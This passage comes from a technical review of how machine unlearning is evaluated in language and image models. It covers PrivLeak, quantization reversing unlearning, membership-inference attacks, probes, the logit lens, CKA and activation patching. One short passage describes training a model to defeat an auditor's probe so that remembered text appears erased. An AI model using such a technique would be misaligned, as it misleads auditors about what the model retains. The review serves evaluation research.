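PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

expressed as a percentage, with zero as the ideal. Lee and colleagues compute the AUC from Min-K, but they count the pairs in the opposite direction. Their AUC is the chance that the forget-set text looks *less* familiar, so it is close to 0 for the original model, which remembers the forget set well. A negative PrivLeak means under-unlearning and a positive one means over-unlearning.

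Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.50 and two unlearned models have AUCs of 0.40 and 0.60. Their PrivLeak scores are −20% and +20%, equally far from the target, but a "lower is better" rule would rank the model at 0.40 first. In MUSE's convention, that model has unlearned too little. In a paper that computes AUC the usual way, 0.40 would mean over-unlearning, so the same rule would favor models that unlearn too much. The two models protect the deleted records equally well, because an attacker can turn an AUC of 0.40 into 0.60 by reversing the guesses.

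*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a newer version of the score. It divides the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' AUCs by the retrained model's AUC, then subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0. Both models in the example would score 0.8. Readers are no longer tempted to prefer the lower number, but they can't tell from the score whether a model's AUC is above or below the retrained model's. Dorna and colleagues combine four comparisons with the retrained model into a privacy score, which overturns their TOFU ranking.

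### The 2024 results on MUSE

The table shows PrivLeak for the eight methods in the original MUSE study, beside the verbatim and knowledge scores for the news articles. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

| Model | Verbatim, news | Knowledge, news | PrivLeak, news | PrivLeak, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
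| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | −57.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | −25.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | −24.3 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | −26.5 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | −30.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set predictions held near the original's | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | −40.2 |
| NPO with retain-set predictions held near the original's | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | −43.5 |
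| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | −57.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 56.5 |

On the news articles, Who's Harry Potter is the closest to the retrained model by verbatim score but the furthest from it by PrivLeak. GradDiff is the closest on knowledge but ranks second to last on PrivLeak. Gradient ascent by itself scores best on PrivLeak, but the resulting model has no utility. A broken model can do well on this test because it may assign equally low probabilities to seen and unseen articles.

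Lee and colleagues count a PrivLeak within 5 points of zero as a pass, and no method in their table passes. They also label the news score of Who's Harry Potter as under-unlearning, which contradicts their own rule for positive scores and is probably a mistake.

The order of the last six methods on news means little. With a retrained AUC of 0.47, PrivLeak can range from −100% to about +113%, and all six are close to one end or the other. Who's Harry Potter has an AUC of about 0.98, and the last two NPO and gradient ascent variants have about 0.02. An outsider could exploit any of these almost equally well. The over-unlearned models rank lower mainly because the scale extends further on the positive side.

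The retain loss affected the direction of the error more than the forget loss did. With the same retain loss, replacing gradient ascent with NPO changed the news score by at most 2.3 points. Changing the retain loss moved the score by about 200 points, from extreme over-unlearning to extreme under-unlearning.

NPO with ordinary retain-set training under-unlearns according to its knowledge score, but it also over-unlearns, because the model assigns the text of the articles such low probability that they stand out from unseen ones. Giving the model a single label would hide one of these failures.

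### How 4-bit compression reverses the verdict

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, reran six of the MUSE methods and measured PrivLeak before and after quantization. The table gives some of their results for news.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
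|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | not given | −2.2 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 40.4 | 39.5 | 24.5 |
| NPO alone | 14.5 | 15.0 | −71.6 |
| GradDiff | 87.1 | 93.5 | −99.1 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 107.2 | 106.3 | −99.8 |

At 4 bits, the last two models go from extreme over-unlearning to almost the same score as the original model. The retrained model's score hardly changes, so compression alone does not make unseen text score like training text. Verbatim reproduction also returns. For NPO with retain-set training, the verbatim score rises from 0.3 to 33.2, compared with 34.2 for the original model at 4 bits.

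This happens because these methods change the weights very little. Compression divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the steps are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to different steps and the change survives. Small changes like this are common because unlearning usually uses a low learning rate to protect utility.

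Compression to 4 bits also changes the ranking. NPO used alone is closest to zero at full precision, while gradient ascent used alone is closest at 4 bits. In the original MUSE study, gradient ascent was already ahead at full precision, with 5.2 against 24.4 for NPO, so the ranking depends on the run too. Both models have lost all their utility at full precision.

On the Harry Potter books, compression doesn't reverse the sign of PrivLeak, and the score can even improve while the model recovers text it was meant to forget. At 4 bits, GradDiff's PrivLeak moves from −56.5 to −35.2, closer to the ideal, but its verbatim score rises from 0 to 17.9 and its knowledge score from 2.9 to 33.7. Someone who looked only at PrivLeak would conclude that compression had helped the model forget.

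Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With this change, GradDiff's privacy score on the books was nearly the same at full precision (−6.4) and at 4 bits (−6.3), but its accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

### One rule for all examples, or one for each

All the scores so far are average-case attacks, which apply the same rule to every example. This works badly when some texts are naturally much easier to predict than others. Suppose a cliché has a loss of 1.0 in a model that never saw it, while an odd sentence almost always has a loss of about 6.0 in models that never saw it. If the odd sentence has a loss of 5.2 after unlearning, it still looks unfamiliar next to the cliché, but 5.2 is low for that sentence, which suggests that the model still remembers some of it.

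A per-example attack supplies that knowledge by training many other models, known as shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call their version U-LiRA. For each example, they train one group of models that learn the example and then unlearn it, and another group that never see it. They fit a bell curve to each group's outputs on that example. If *o* is the output of the model under test, the estimated probability that it once trained on the example is

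*P* = *N*ᵤ(*o*) / (*N*ᵤ(*o*) + *N*ᵣ(*o*))

where *N*ᵤ and *N*ᵣ are the heights of the curves for the models that unlearned the example and the models that never saw it. If the odd sentence's losses average 5.0 in the first group and 6.0 in the second, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, a loss of 5.2 gives a probability of about 97%. Because the comparison is between models reading the same sentence, it avoids the need for a matched set of unseen texts when fitting the curves.

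For their main results, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and unlearned 40 random sets of 200 images from each. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two best unlearning methods, the average-case attack fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the average-case attack. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, which suggests that an attack that needs little compute can sometimes rank methods even when it badly understates the risk.

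For their language-model experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 invented items. The invented items were random strings, private details about fictional people, and false or hostile answers to harmless questions. They then tried to make the model unlearn each kind using either gradient ascent or continued training on the retain set. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% except on the random strings. With continued training, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model now assigned them abnormally low probability. Both methods failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is better.

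It is hard to stop unlearning each example at the right moment. In a further test on the random strings, Hayes and colleagues dropped a string from unlearning once its loss passed the average for models that had not been trained on it. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because unlearning the other strings lowered the probability the model assigned to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

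### Looking for the most exposed examples

A few people's records can also be easy to identify even when the average score looks good. Suppose an attack recognises 20 of 1,000 deleted records with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.51, so forgetting looks almost perfect. Privacy researchers therefore often report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of deleted examples that an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples. Guessing gives 1%, and this attack gives about 3%.

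*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025) uses this measure in RULI, a modified version of U-LiRA. RULI targets examples that the original model memorised strongly, and it tests privacy and efficacy separately, whereas U-LiRA combines them. The privacy test compares models that learned and then unlearned an example with models that never saw it but unlearned other data. The efficacy test compares the models that learned and unlearned the example with retrained models that unlearned nothing. The distinction matters because unlearning also changes how a model responds to examples it has never seen.

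The next table gives detection rates from the privacy test on CIFAR-10 image classifiers. ℓ1-sparse removes small weights and trains the rest on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. NegGrad+ works like GradDiff, and GA+ runs gradient ascent, then trains on the retain set.

| Method | Random images | Strongly memorised images, unlearned along with weakly memorised ones |
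|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 22.8% |

The harder test raises every rate but leaves the order unchanged. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may not replicate. In a separate comparison averaged over ten runs, most of the increase came from the choice of images. For SCRUB, Naderloui and colleagues' own implementation of U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random images from one class and 8.6% of the strongly memorised ones. Switching to RULI's test raised the rate for memorised images only to 11.8%. For ℓ1-sparse, the switch made no useful difference.

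The ranking of ℓ1-sparse and SCRUB changes between RULI's privacy and efficacy tests. In the same ten runs, the privacy test detected 1.4% of the images for ℓ1-sparse and 11.8% for SCRUB, so ℓ1-sparse did clearly better. On the efficacy test, the rates were 23.3% and 8.8%, so SCRUB did better.

A likely reason is that ℓ1-sparse reduces memorisation across all the training data, including the retain set, where it should stay. In another CIFAR-10 test, its accuracy on strongly memorised images in the retain set was 45%, against 96% for the retrained model. The reduced memorisation makes it hard for an outsider to tell deleted images from unseen ones, but the model doesn't behave like one retrained without the deleted images.

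A stronger attack can also separate methods that look tied. In a test on TinyImageNet, a larger image collection, the forget set held 250 images, all strongly memorised. An average-case attack detected 2.3% of them after unlearning with ℓ1-sparse and 2.0% after SCRUB, a difference of less than one image. RULI, the stronger attack, detected 2.4% and 11.7% respectively. The similar ranking that Hayes and colleagues found across weaker and stronger attacks is therefore not guaranteed, especially when the weaker attack performs close to guessing.

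Naderloui and colleagues also tested RULI on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. After unlearning based on gradient ascent, RULI detected up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences at a 1% false alarm rate. This is a best case for the attack, measured on short sequences that the models had memorised, so it doesn't show the detection rate for ordinary documents in a large model.

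The main obstacle to wider use is the number of models to train. For 1,200 targets, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training a single shadow model, and RULI about 36 times. Their image experiments used 90 shadow models. On TOFU, training a one-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes, so training 90 would take about 15 hours before any unlearning. For a large commercial model, training even one shadow model would usually be impractical.

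## Looking for knowledge left inside the model

All the scores so far use a model's text or token probabilities, which it produces at the end of its calculation. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get one number per possible next token, then converts these numbers into probabilities. If unlearning mainly changes the last steps, the fact it was meant to remove may remain in the earlier hidden states.

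The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied unlearning to only the last layer, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. When they used NegGrad+ to forget one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to 0% on that class and was 93.1% on the others. Unlearning the whole network gave 0% and 92.9%. Output accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, although the first still has all of the original model's internal features.

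The same thing can happen in a language model, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between the output numbers. If two tokens have output numbers of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and adding 5 to both numbers doesn't change that. A model could therefore encode a fact along a direction in its hidden states that raises every token's number equally, and its output would not show it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output can carry no information about a fact while the hidden state carries any amount. The proof shows only that this is possible, so finding out whether a particular method leaves knowledge behind requires measurements inside the network.

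### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to read information from a model's hidden states without changing the model. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The evaluator pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs both pairs through the model, and saves the last token's hidden state at every layer. The evaluator then trains a linear classifier for each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, picks the layer whose classifier scores best on a development set, and reports that classifier's score on test questions.

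*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used probes on the Who's Harry Potter version of Llama 2. GPT-4 wrote 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one that was either easy to rule out or plausible. With easy wrong answers, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. With plausible ones, they were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model.

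In this case, a different output test would have been enough to suggest that the model still had the knowledge. The unlearned model's score fell by 77% on its developers' metric, which is based on Harry Potter references in the model's continuations of a text. But it answered trivia questions about as well as the original model, and slightly better when it had to write short answers.

The main objection to probes is that a probe may learn the fact during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving each word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the random one has a selectivity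 of only 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence of what the model knows.

The evaluator can also test the probe on facts that were not in its training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains probes only on rules that the model should keep and tests them on deleted rules. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trains a probe on several memorised passages and tests it on another. That probe still worked after five published unlearning methods, but the direction it reads is separate from the mechanism that recites the text. Its success therefore shows that the model still contains a sign that the passage was memorised, but doesn't show that someone could recover the passage.

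The other essential control is a probe on the retrained model. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Random-label trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant weights. UNSIR uses specially built noise to damage the model's performance on the class, then repairs the rest of the model. SVD removes directions that the forgotten class uses.

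| Model | Model's own accuracy (%) | Linear probe's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| Random-label | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 |

The retrained model's training data excluded the forgotten class, yet a probe identified that class 77% of the time. The features the model learned from other pictures also suit this class, and the probe was trained on labelled examples of it. Probe accuracy of 67% or 75% is therefore no evidence of retained knowledge. SalUn, Random-label and UNSIR score above the retrained model and may have left some knowledge of the class in place.

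Five of the six methods have zero output accuracy, but their probe accuracies span 31 points. SVD has the lowest probe accuracy and SCRUB has the closest to the retrained model's, so the winner depends on which of these counts as best. In a test of forgetting one class of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the probe scored 85.2% on the retrained model. That was higher than on the original model (75.0%) or after any of the unlearning methods, so the probe showed no sign of leftover knowledge in that test.

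*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a more informative result, also for image classifiers. The probe scored 45.1% on the retrained model and between 70% and 83% on four unlearned models whose own accuracy on the class was near zero. Since the retrained model's score varies this much between studies, evaluators need to measure it with their own probe and forget set. The score should be much lower for invented authors, because nothing else in the training data helps a model infer where one was born.

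A probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at the chosen point. RMU does well against linear probes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered information from models unlearned with RMU by using a probe that writes text. They copied the model's output matrix, trained the copy to produce true answers from one layer's hidden states, and tested it on held-out forget-set questions. On one MUSE question about the year of a party, the NPO model answered 2004, while the probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

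One such answer could be luck. A more flexible probe also makes the original objection stronger. For Llama-2-7B, the output matrix has about 131 million trainable parameters, so the probe could learn a lot on its own.

Developers can also train a model to defeat a particular probe. The method in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* changes the hidden states only along the direction that the probe uses. The probe's accuracy then falls below chance, even though memorised passages remain easy to separate from others. An auditor who looked only at that accuracy would wrongly report that the knowledge had been erased.

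### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the fact by itself. The evaluator takes a hidden state *x* from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

P(next token) = softmax(*W* *x*)

where *W* is the model's output matrix and softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) explains that this works because hidden states gradually approach the final output as they pass through the layers.

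Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, often found a "deleted" answer among the most probable tokens in the middle layers, even though it had disappeared by the last layer. Their attack collects the top *k* tokens from each of a set of layers and counts as successful if the answer is among them. With ten tokens from each of 20 layers, the attacker has up to 200 guesses, which could easily include the name of a large country, such as "Spain" in their illustration, by luck. A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence that the knowledge remains if the same attack fails on a model retrained without the deleted information.

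Developers sometimes give a negative result too much weight. *FALCON* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, reports that the logit lens recovered almost nothing from its model, and treats this as evidence that the method fundamentally changed the model's internal representations. The representations may well have changed, but the knowledge could still be there. The lens always uses the same matrix, so if unlearning rotates the hidden states, the lens may miss a fact that the model's later layers can still use.

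### Comparing whole representations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the rotation problem by comparing how two models arrange the same set of inputs. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations at one layer, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if both models treat the same inputs as similar to the same degree. *POUR* (2025) uses CKA because rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't affect it.

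*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) counts a high CKA between the unlearned and retrained models as successful unlearning. But *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that unlearning does not always bring a model closer to the retrained one. *AI Engram* (2026) reports CKA values below 1 between models retrained with different seeds, so even two retrained models don't match perfectly.

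A CKA near 1 between the original and unlearned models doesn't show that unlearning failed. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), unlearning harmful text in LLaVA, a model that reads text and images, cut the success rate of harmful image prompts from 86% to 1%, yet the CKA for those images was still 0.95.

Small forget sets create another problem, because leaving a few examples out of training hardly changes the overall arrangement of the model's representations. Suppose the original model has a CKA of 0.98 with the retrained model, and unlearning raises this to 0.985. If a score runs from 0 at the original's value to 1 at a perfect match, that change of 0.005 earns a score of 0.25, even though random differences between training runs could easily be larger.

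CKA also describes a whole set of inputs, while a deletion request may concern one person's record. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) therefore compares hidden states record by record. Its main score takes the similarity between each forget-set record's hidden states in the unlearned and retrained models, averages these similarities, and subtracts the median similarity for retain-set records. Zero is ideal, and a negative score means the forget-set records match the retrained model less well than the retain-set records do.

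The study tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and plain training on the retain set, using small networks and ten tabular datasets. On average, all four methods passed the usual output checks. The main score was negative for every method at each of three forget-set sizes, and significantly so in 10 of the 12 cases. The gaps were only 0.0008 to 0.0047, and the score did not distinguish between any two methods.

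Cosma and Finke conclude that the leftover traces come from the unlearning task itself, regardless of the method. The score may also be too coarse to show differences between methods. When they subtracted the retain set's mean similarity instead of its median, the sign changed in 5 of the 12 cases, so the result depends heavily on a minor choice in the formula.

The second score needs no retrained model. It ranks how close each forget-set record is to its nearest neighbour in the retain set against how close retain-set records are to theirs. The ideal score is 0.5. This score also could not separate the four methods on tabular data, where 89% of its variation came from the choice of dataset. It was more informative for a network trained on face photographs, where scores for the people to be forgotten ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning. Gradient ascent left the score at 0.70 or above,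 while SCRUB overshot to 0.24 on the smallest forget set.

### Activation patching and the Unlearning Depth Score

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one model into another, which then finishes the computation. If the second model can still produce the fact, the copied state contained something it could use, or at least did not prevent it from producing the fact.

The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turns this into a number between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues patch activations into the original model because it still contains the facts and can use whatever knowledge remains in the unlearned model's activations. They first split each TOFU answer into an opening, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the words that state the fact, such as "historical fiction". The calculation then has six steps.

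1. Give the original model the question and the true answer, and record the log-probability of each token of the fact.
2. Run the retrained model on the same text. Copy its hidden states at one layer into the original model, at the positions that predict the fact, and measure the average drop in log-probability, Δ₁. Repeat this for every layer.
3. Keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
4. Repeat the patching with the unlearned model's hidden states to get a second drop, Δ₂, for each layer.
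5. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ for each kept layer, and replace results below 0 with 0 and above 1 with 1.
6. Average these ratios, giving each layer a weight of Δ₁, and then average over all the facts.

For one fact, this gives

UDS = Σ Δ₁ × clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

where clip is the replacement in step 5 and the sums run over the kept layers. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's hidden states work as well as the original's own. A score of 1 means that they do at least as much damage as those of a model that never learned the fact.

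The baseline in step 2 matters because the original model can partly undo the effect of a patch. The patch replaces only the positions that predict the fact, so later layers can still use the author's name from the question. When the patch is in an early layer, enough layers remain to recover the answer, and Δ₁ stays close to zero. Step 3 drops these early layers because they would make any model look as if it had kept the fact.

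Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models that had never seen some of the forget set. A one-billion-parameter model that had not seen 10% of the facts scored 0.15, and one that had not seen half of them scored 0.50. An overall score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model has none of the knowledge for half the facts, or that it has lost about half of its knowledge of each fact. Distinguishing the two requires the scores for individual facts.

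### One fact, two verdicts

Lee and colleagues compare UDS with a logit-lens score on a model unlearned with IdkDPO, using the fact "historical fiction". Both scores use the same weighting, but the logit-lens score reads each hidden state directly through the original model's output matrix instead of passing it through the remaining layers.

| Layer | Lens Δ₁ | Patching Δ₁ | Lens Δ₂ | Patching Δ₂ | Lens ratio | Patching ratio |
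|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | below 0.05 | 0.250 | not used | 0.667 | not used |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.053 | 0.812 | −0.059 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 0.838 | 2.062 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 1.299 | 2.465 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| All layers | | | | | **0.801** | **0.209** |

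The table lists every other layer, so its rows alone give slightly lower totals of 0.76 and 0.20.

IdkDPO removed about 80% of the fact as measured by the lens, but only about 20% as measured by patching. At layer 13, patching in the retrained model's hidden states cuts the average token probability to 27% of its original value (e^(−1.299) ≈ 0.27), while patching in the unlearned model's hidden states cuts it only to 74%. The lens recovers the fact less well from the unlearned model than from a model that never knew it, which suggests that IdkDPO changed how the model encodes the fact without removing it.

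At layer 15, the last in this model, both methods give the same ratio because no layers remain to process the hidden state. That last row is also very close to the unlearned model's prediction. When given the true opening of the answer, the model still assigns the fact about 65% of its original probability. In this example, a simple probability score would have detected the knowledge that the logit lens missed.

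### What UDS shows about refusals, and what it misses

In one model that IdkNLL had trained to answer "I don't know", the depth of unlearning varied greatly by question type.

| Type of fact | Questions | Average UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

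The overall score of 0.076 is low, but even that makes the method look better than it is, because yes-or-no questions are only 6% of the total and contribute almost half of the score. For names, titles and other details, the model's hidden states are nearly as useful as the original model's.

Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers. The position of the fact could also explain the result. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where IdkNLL trains the model to begin a refusal. A name comes later, after the evaluator has supplied an opening such as "The author's full name is". The model has had little training in refusing at that point, so it may answer as it did before unlearning. Testing yes-or-no facts in the middle of a sentence would help separate the two explanations.

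The clipping in step 5 hides over-unlearning. If Δ₁ is 1.7, a model with a Δ₂ of 1.7 and one with a Δ₂ of 5 both get a ratio of 1, although the second may have badly damaged hidden states. Lee and colleagues recommend reading UDS together with utility, but utility can miss this damage, just as it can when paired with TOFU forget quality. Publishing the ratios without the upper limit would reveal the damage.

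UDS also needs a retrained model for the baseline. Without one, an evaluator can skip step 2 and average Δ₂ over all layers and facts. This ranked 150 unlearned models almost the same way as full UDS, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but the resulting score has no fixed value that represents complete forgetting.

All of this evidence comes from TOFU, where the facts are short and were added to the model by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues have not tested UDS on MUSE or WMDP, and it is unclear how the score would work for a long passage or a chain of reasoning. On TOFU, UDS did better than 19 other metrics in their reliability tests, and adding it to a combined score made two unlearning methods swap places in the ranking.

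A low UDS doesn't mean an outsider could easily extract the fact. The test uses the original model to read the hidden states, and an attacker may not have a copy of that model.

### Whether internal scores predict recovery

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) tests whether a measurement inside the model can predict the success of real attacks. Peleg and colleagues take a question about a concept, replace the identifying names, and subtract the anonymous version's hidden state from the original's. If the model contains knowledge of the concept, these differences should point in similar directions across many questions. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which the paper calls activation fragmentation.

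Their scores, each measured at the layer where it worked best, separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten language models they tested. Distinguishing some of the world's most famous books from people who don't exist is easier than judging a partly unlearned model.

One test used five methods to unlearn three concepts from each of three models, then used four attacks to try to recover the knowledge. The attacks were in-context learning, which puts helpful text in the prompt; GCG, which searches automatically for a string of characters that brings out the answer; activation steering, which pushes the hidden states in a chosen direction; and membership inference.

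| Attack | Strongest correlation between scatter and recovery | Result when they left out one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | −0.51 | Stable and significant |
| GCG | +0.45 | Mostly stable, not significant |
| Activation steering | +0.48 | Stable, not significant |
| Membership inference | None significant | Neither stable nor significant |

Only in-context learning passed both checks. That attack recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the score tracked small differences in its results.

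A bigger obstacle to ranking models by fragmentation is that its relationship to recovery depends on the attack. Higher fragmentation was associated with less recovery by in-context learning but more recovery by GCG and steering, though these results came from different versions of the fragmentation score. Peleg and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs one coherent direction while the other two attacks benefit from many, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, an evaluator who ranks models by fragmentation has to decide in advance which attack matters, because the model that best resists one attack may be among the most vulnerable to another.

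## Ranking the same models under different scores

Most of the reversals so far have been between methods that were already close. JensUn and GradDiff traded first place on RWKU when the evaluators reworded the questions, and rejection-based methods moved up the rankings when a test required written answers instead of multiple-choice letters. Dorna and colleagues reported a much larger reversal in the paper that introduced OpenUnlearning. They ranked the same eight unlearned models twice, and the method that came last in one ranking came first in the other.

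### Eight models, two rankings

All eight models started as a Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on TOFU. Each has three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

The memorization score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. Dorna and colleagues subtract each from 1, so a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The privacy score combines four membership inference attacks and is highest when the attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retrained model. The utility score combines TOFU's utility measure with a check for gibberish in answers about the forget set.

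The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, as in a 2025 unlearning competition. The alternative ranking leaves out the privacy score.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Place | Without privacy | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.49 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.53 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.40 | 7 |
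| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 4= | 0.76 | 2 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 4= | 0.14 | 8 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 4= | 0.69 | 4 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.71 | 3 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 8 | 0.87 | 1 |

The harmonic mean of several scores is their number divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the two methods that win a ranking, the calculation is

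SimNPO, all three: 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3 / 5.71 = 0.53

GradDiff, all three: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 3 / 335.6 = 0.009

SimNPO, without privacy: 2 / (1/0.32 + 1/1.00) = 2 / 4.13 ≈ 0.49

GradDiff, without privacy: 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 2 / 2.30 = 0.87

In a harmonic mean, a score near zero has such a large reciprocal that it largely determines the total. GradDiff's privacy score contributes 333 of the 335.6 in the denominator, so its memorization score, the best in the table, makes almost no difference. A method with a privacy score of 0.06 can't reach a total above about 0.16 even if its other two scores are perfect, which is why AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO have nearly the same total.

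The rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Of the 25 pairs of methods that don't tie, 19 are in the opposite order in the two rankings, so using one ranking to predict the other would be less accurate than guessing.

The ranking also depends on the kind of average used. With the arithmetic mean of the same three scores, SimNPO would still rank first with 0.65, but GradDiff would rise from last to second with 0.59, and UNDIAL would fall from third to seventh. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a method needs good results on all three scores to get a high total. That is a reasonable aim, but it means each method's worst score largely determines its rank.

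These figures come from the first version of the paper. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Dorna and colleagues count 13 implemented methods instead of nine. Their conference slides still list SimNPO as the best method, but they warn that the ranking is "highly variable" and depends heavily on how the experimenter tunes the models.

### Where the retrained model would finish

The retrained model gets only 0.31 on the memorization score, where higher means more forgetting, because TOFU's templates let it predict many of the words in the answers. Six of the eight methods score higher, so if more forgetting counts as better, they rank above the retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning.

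The retrained model scores 0.58 when memorization, privacy and utility are combined, which would rank it first. The table that leaves out privacy also lists 0.58, which appears to be a copying error. The harmonic mean of the model's memorization score (0.31) and utility score (0.99) is 2 / (1/0.31 + 1/0.99), or 0.47. That would rank it seventh of nine, behind SimNPO and ahead of only UNDIAL and IdkNLL.

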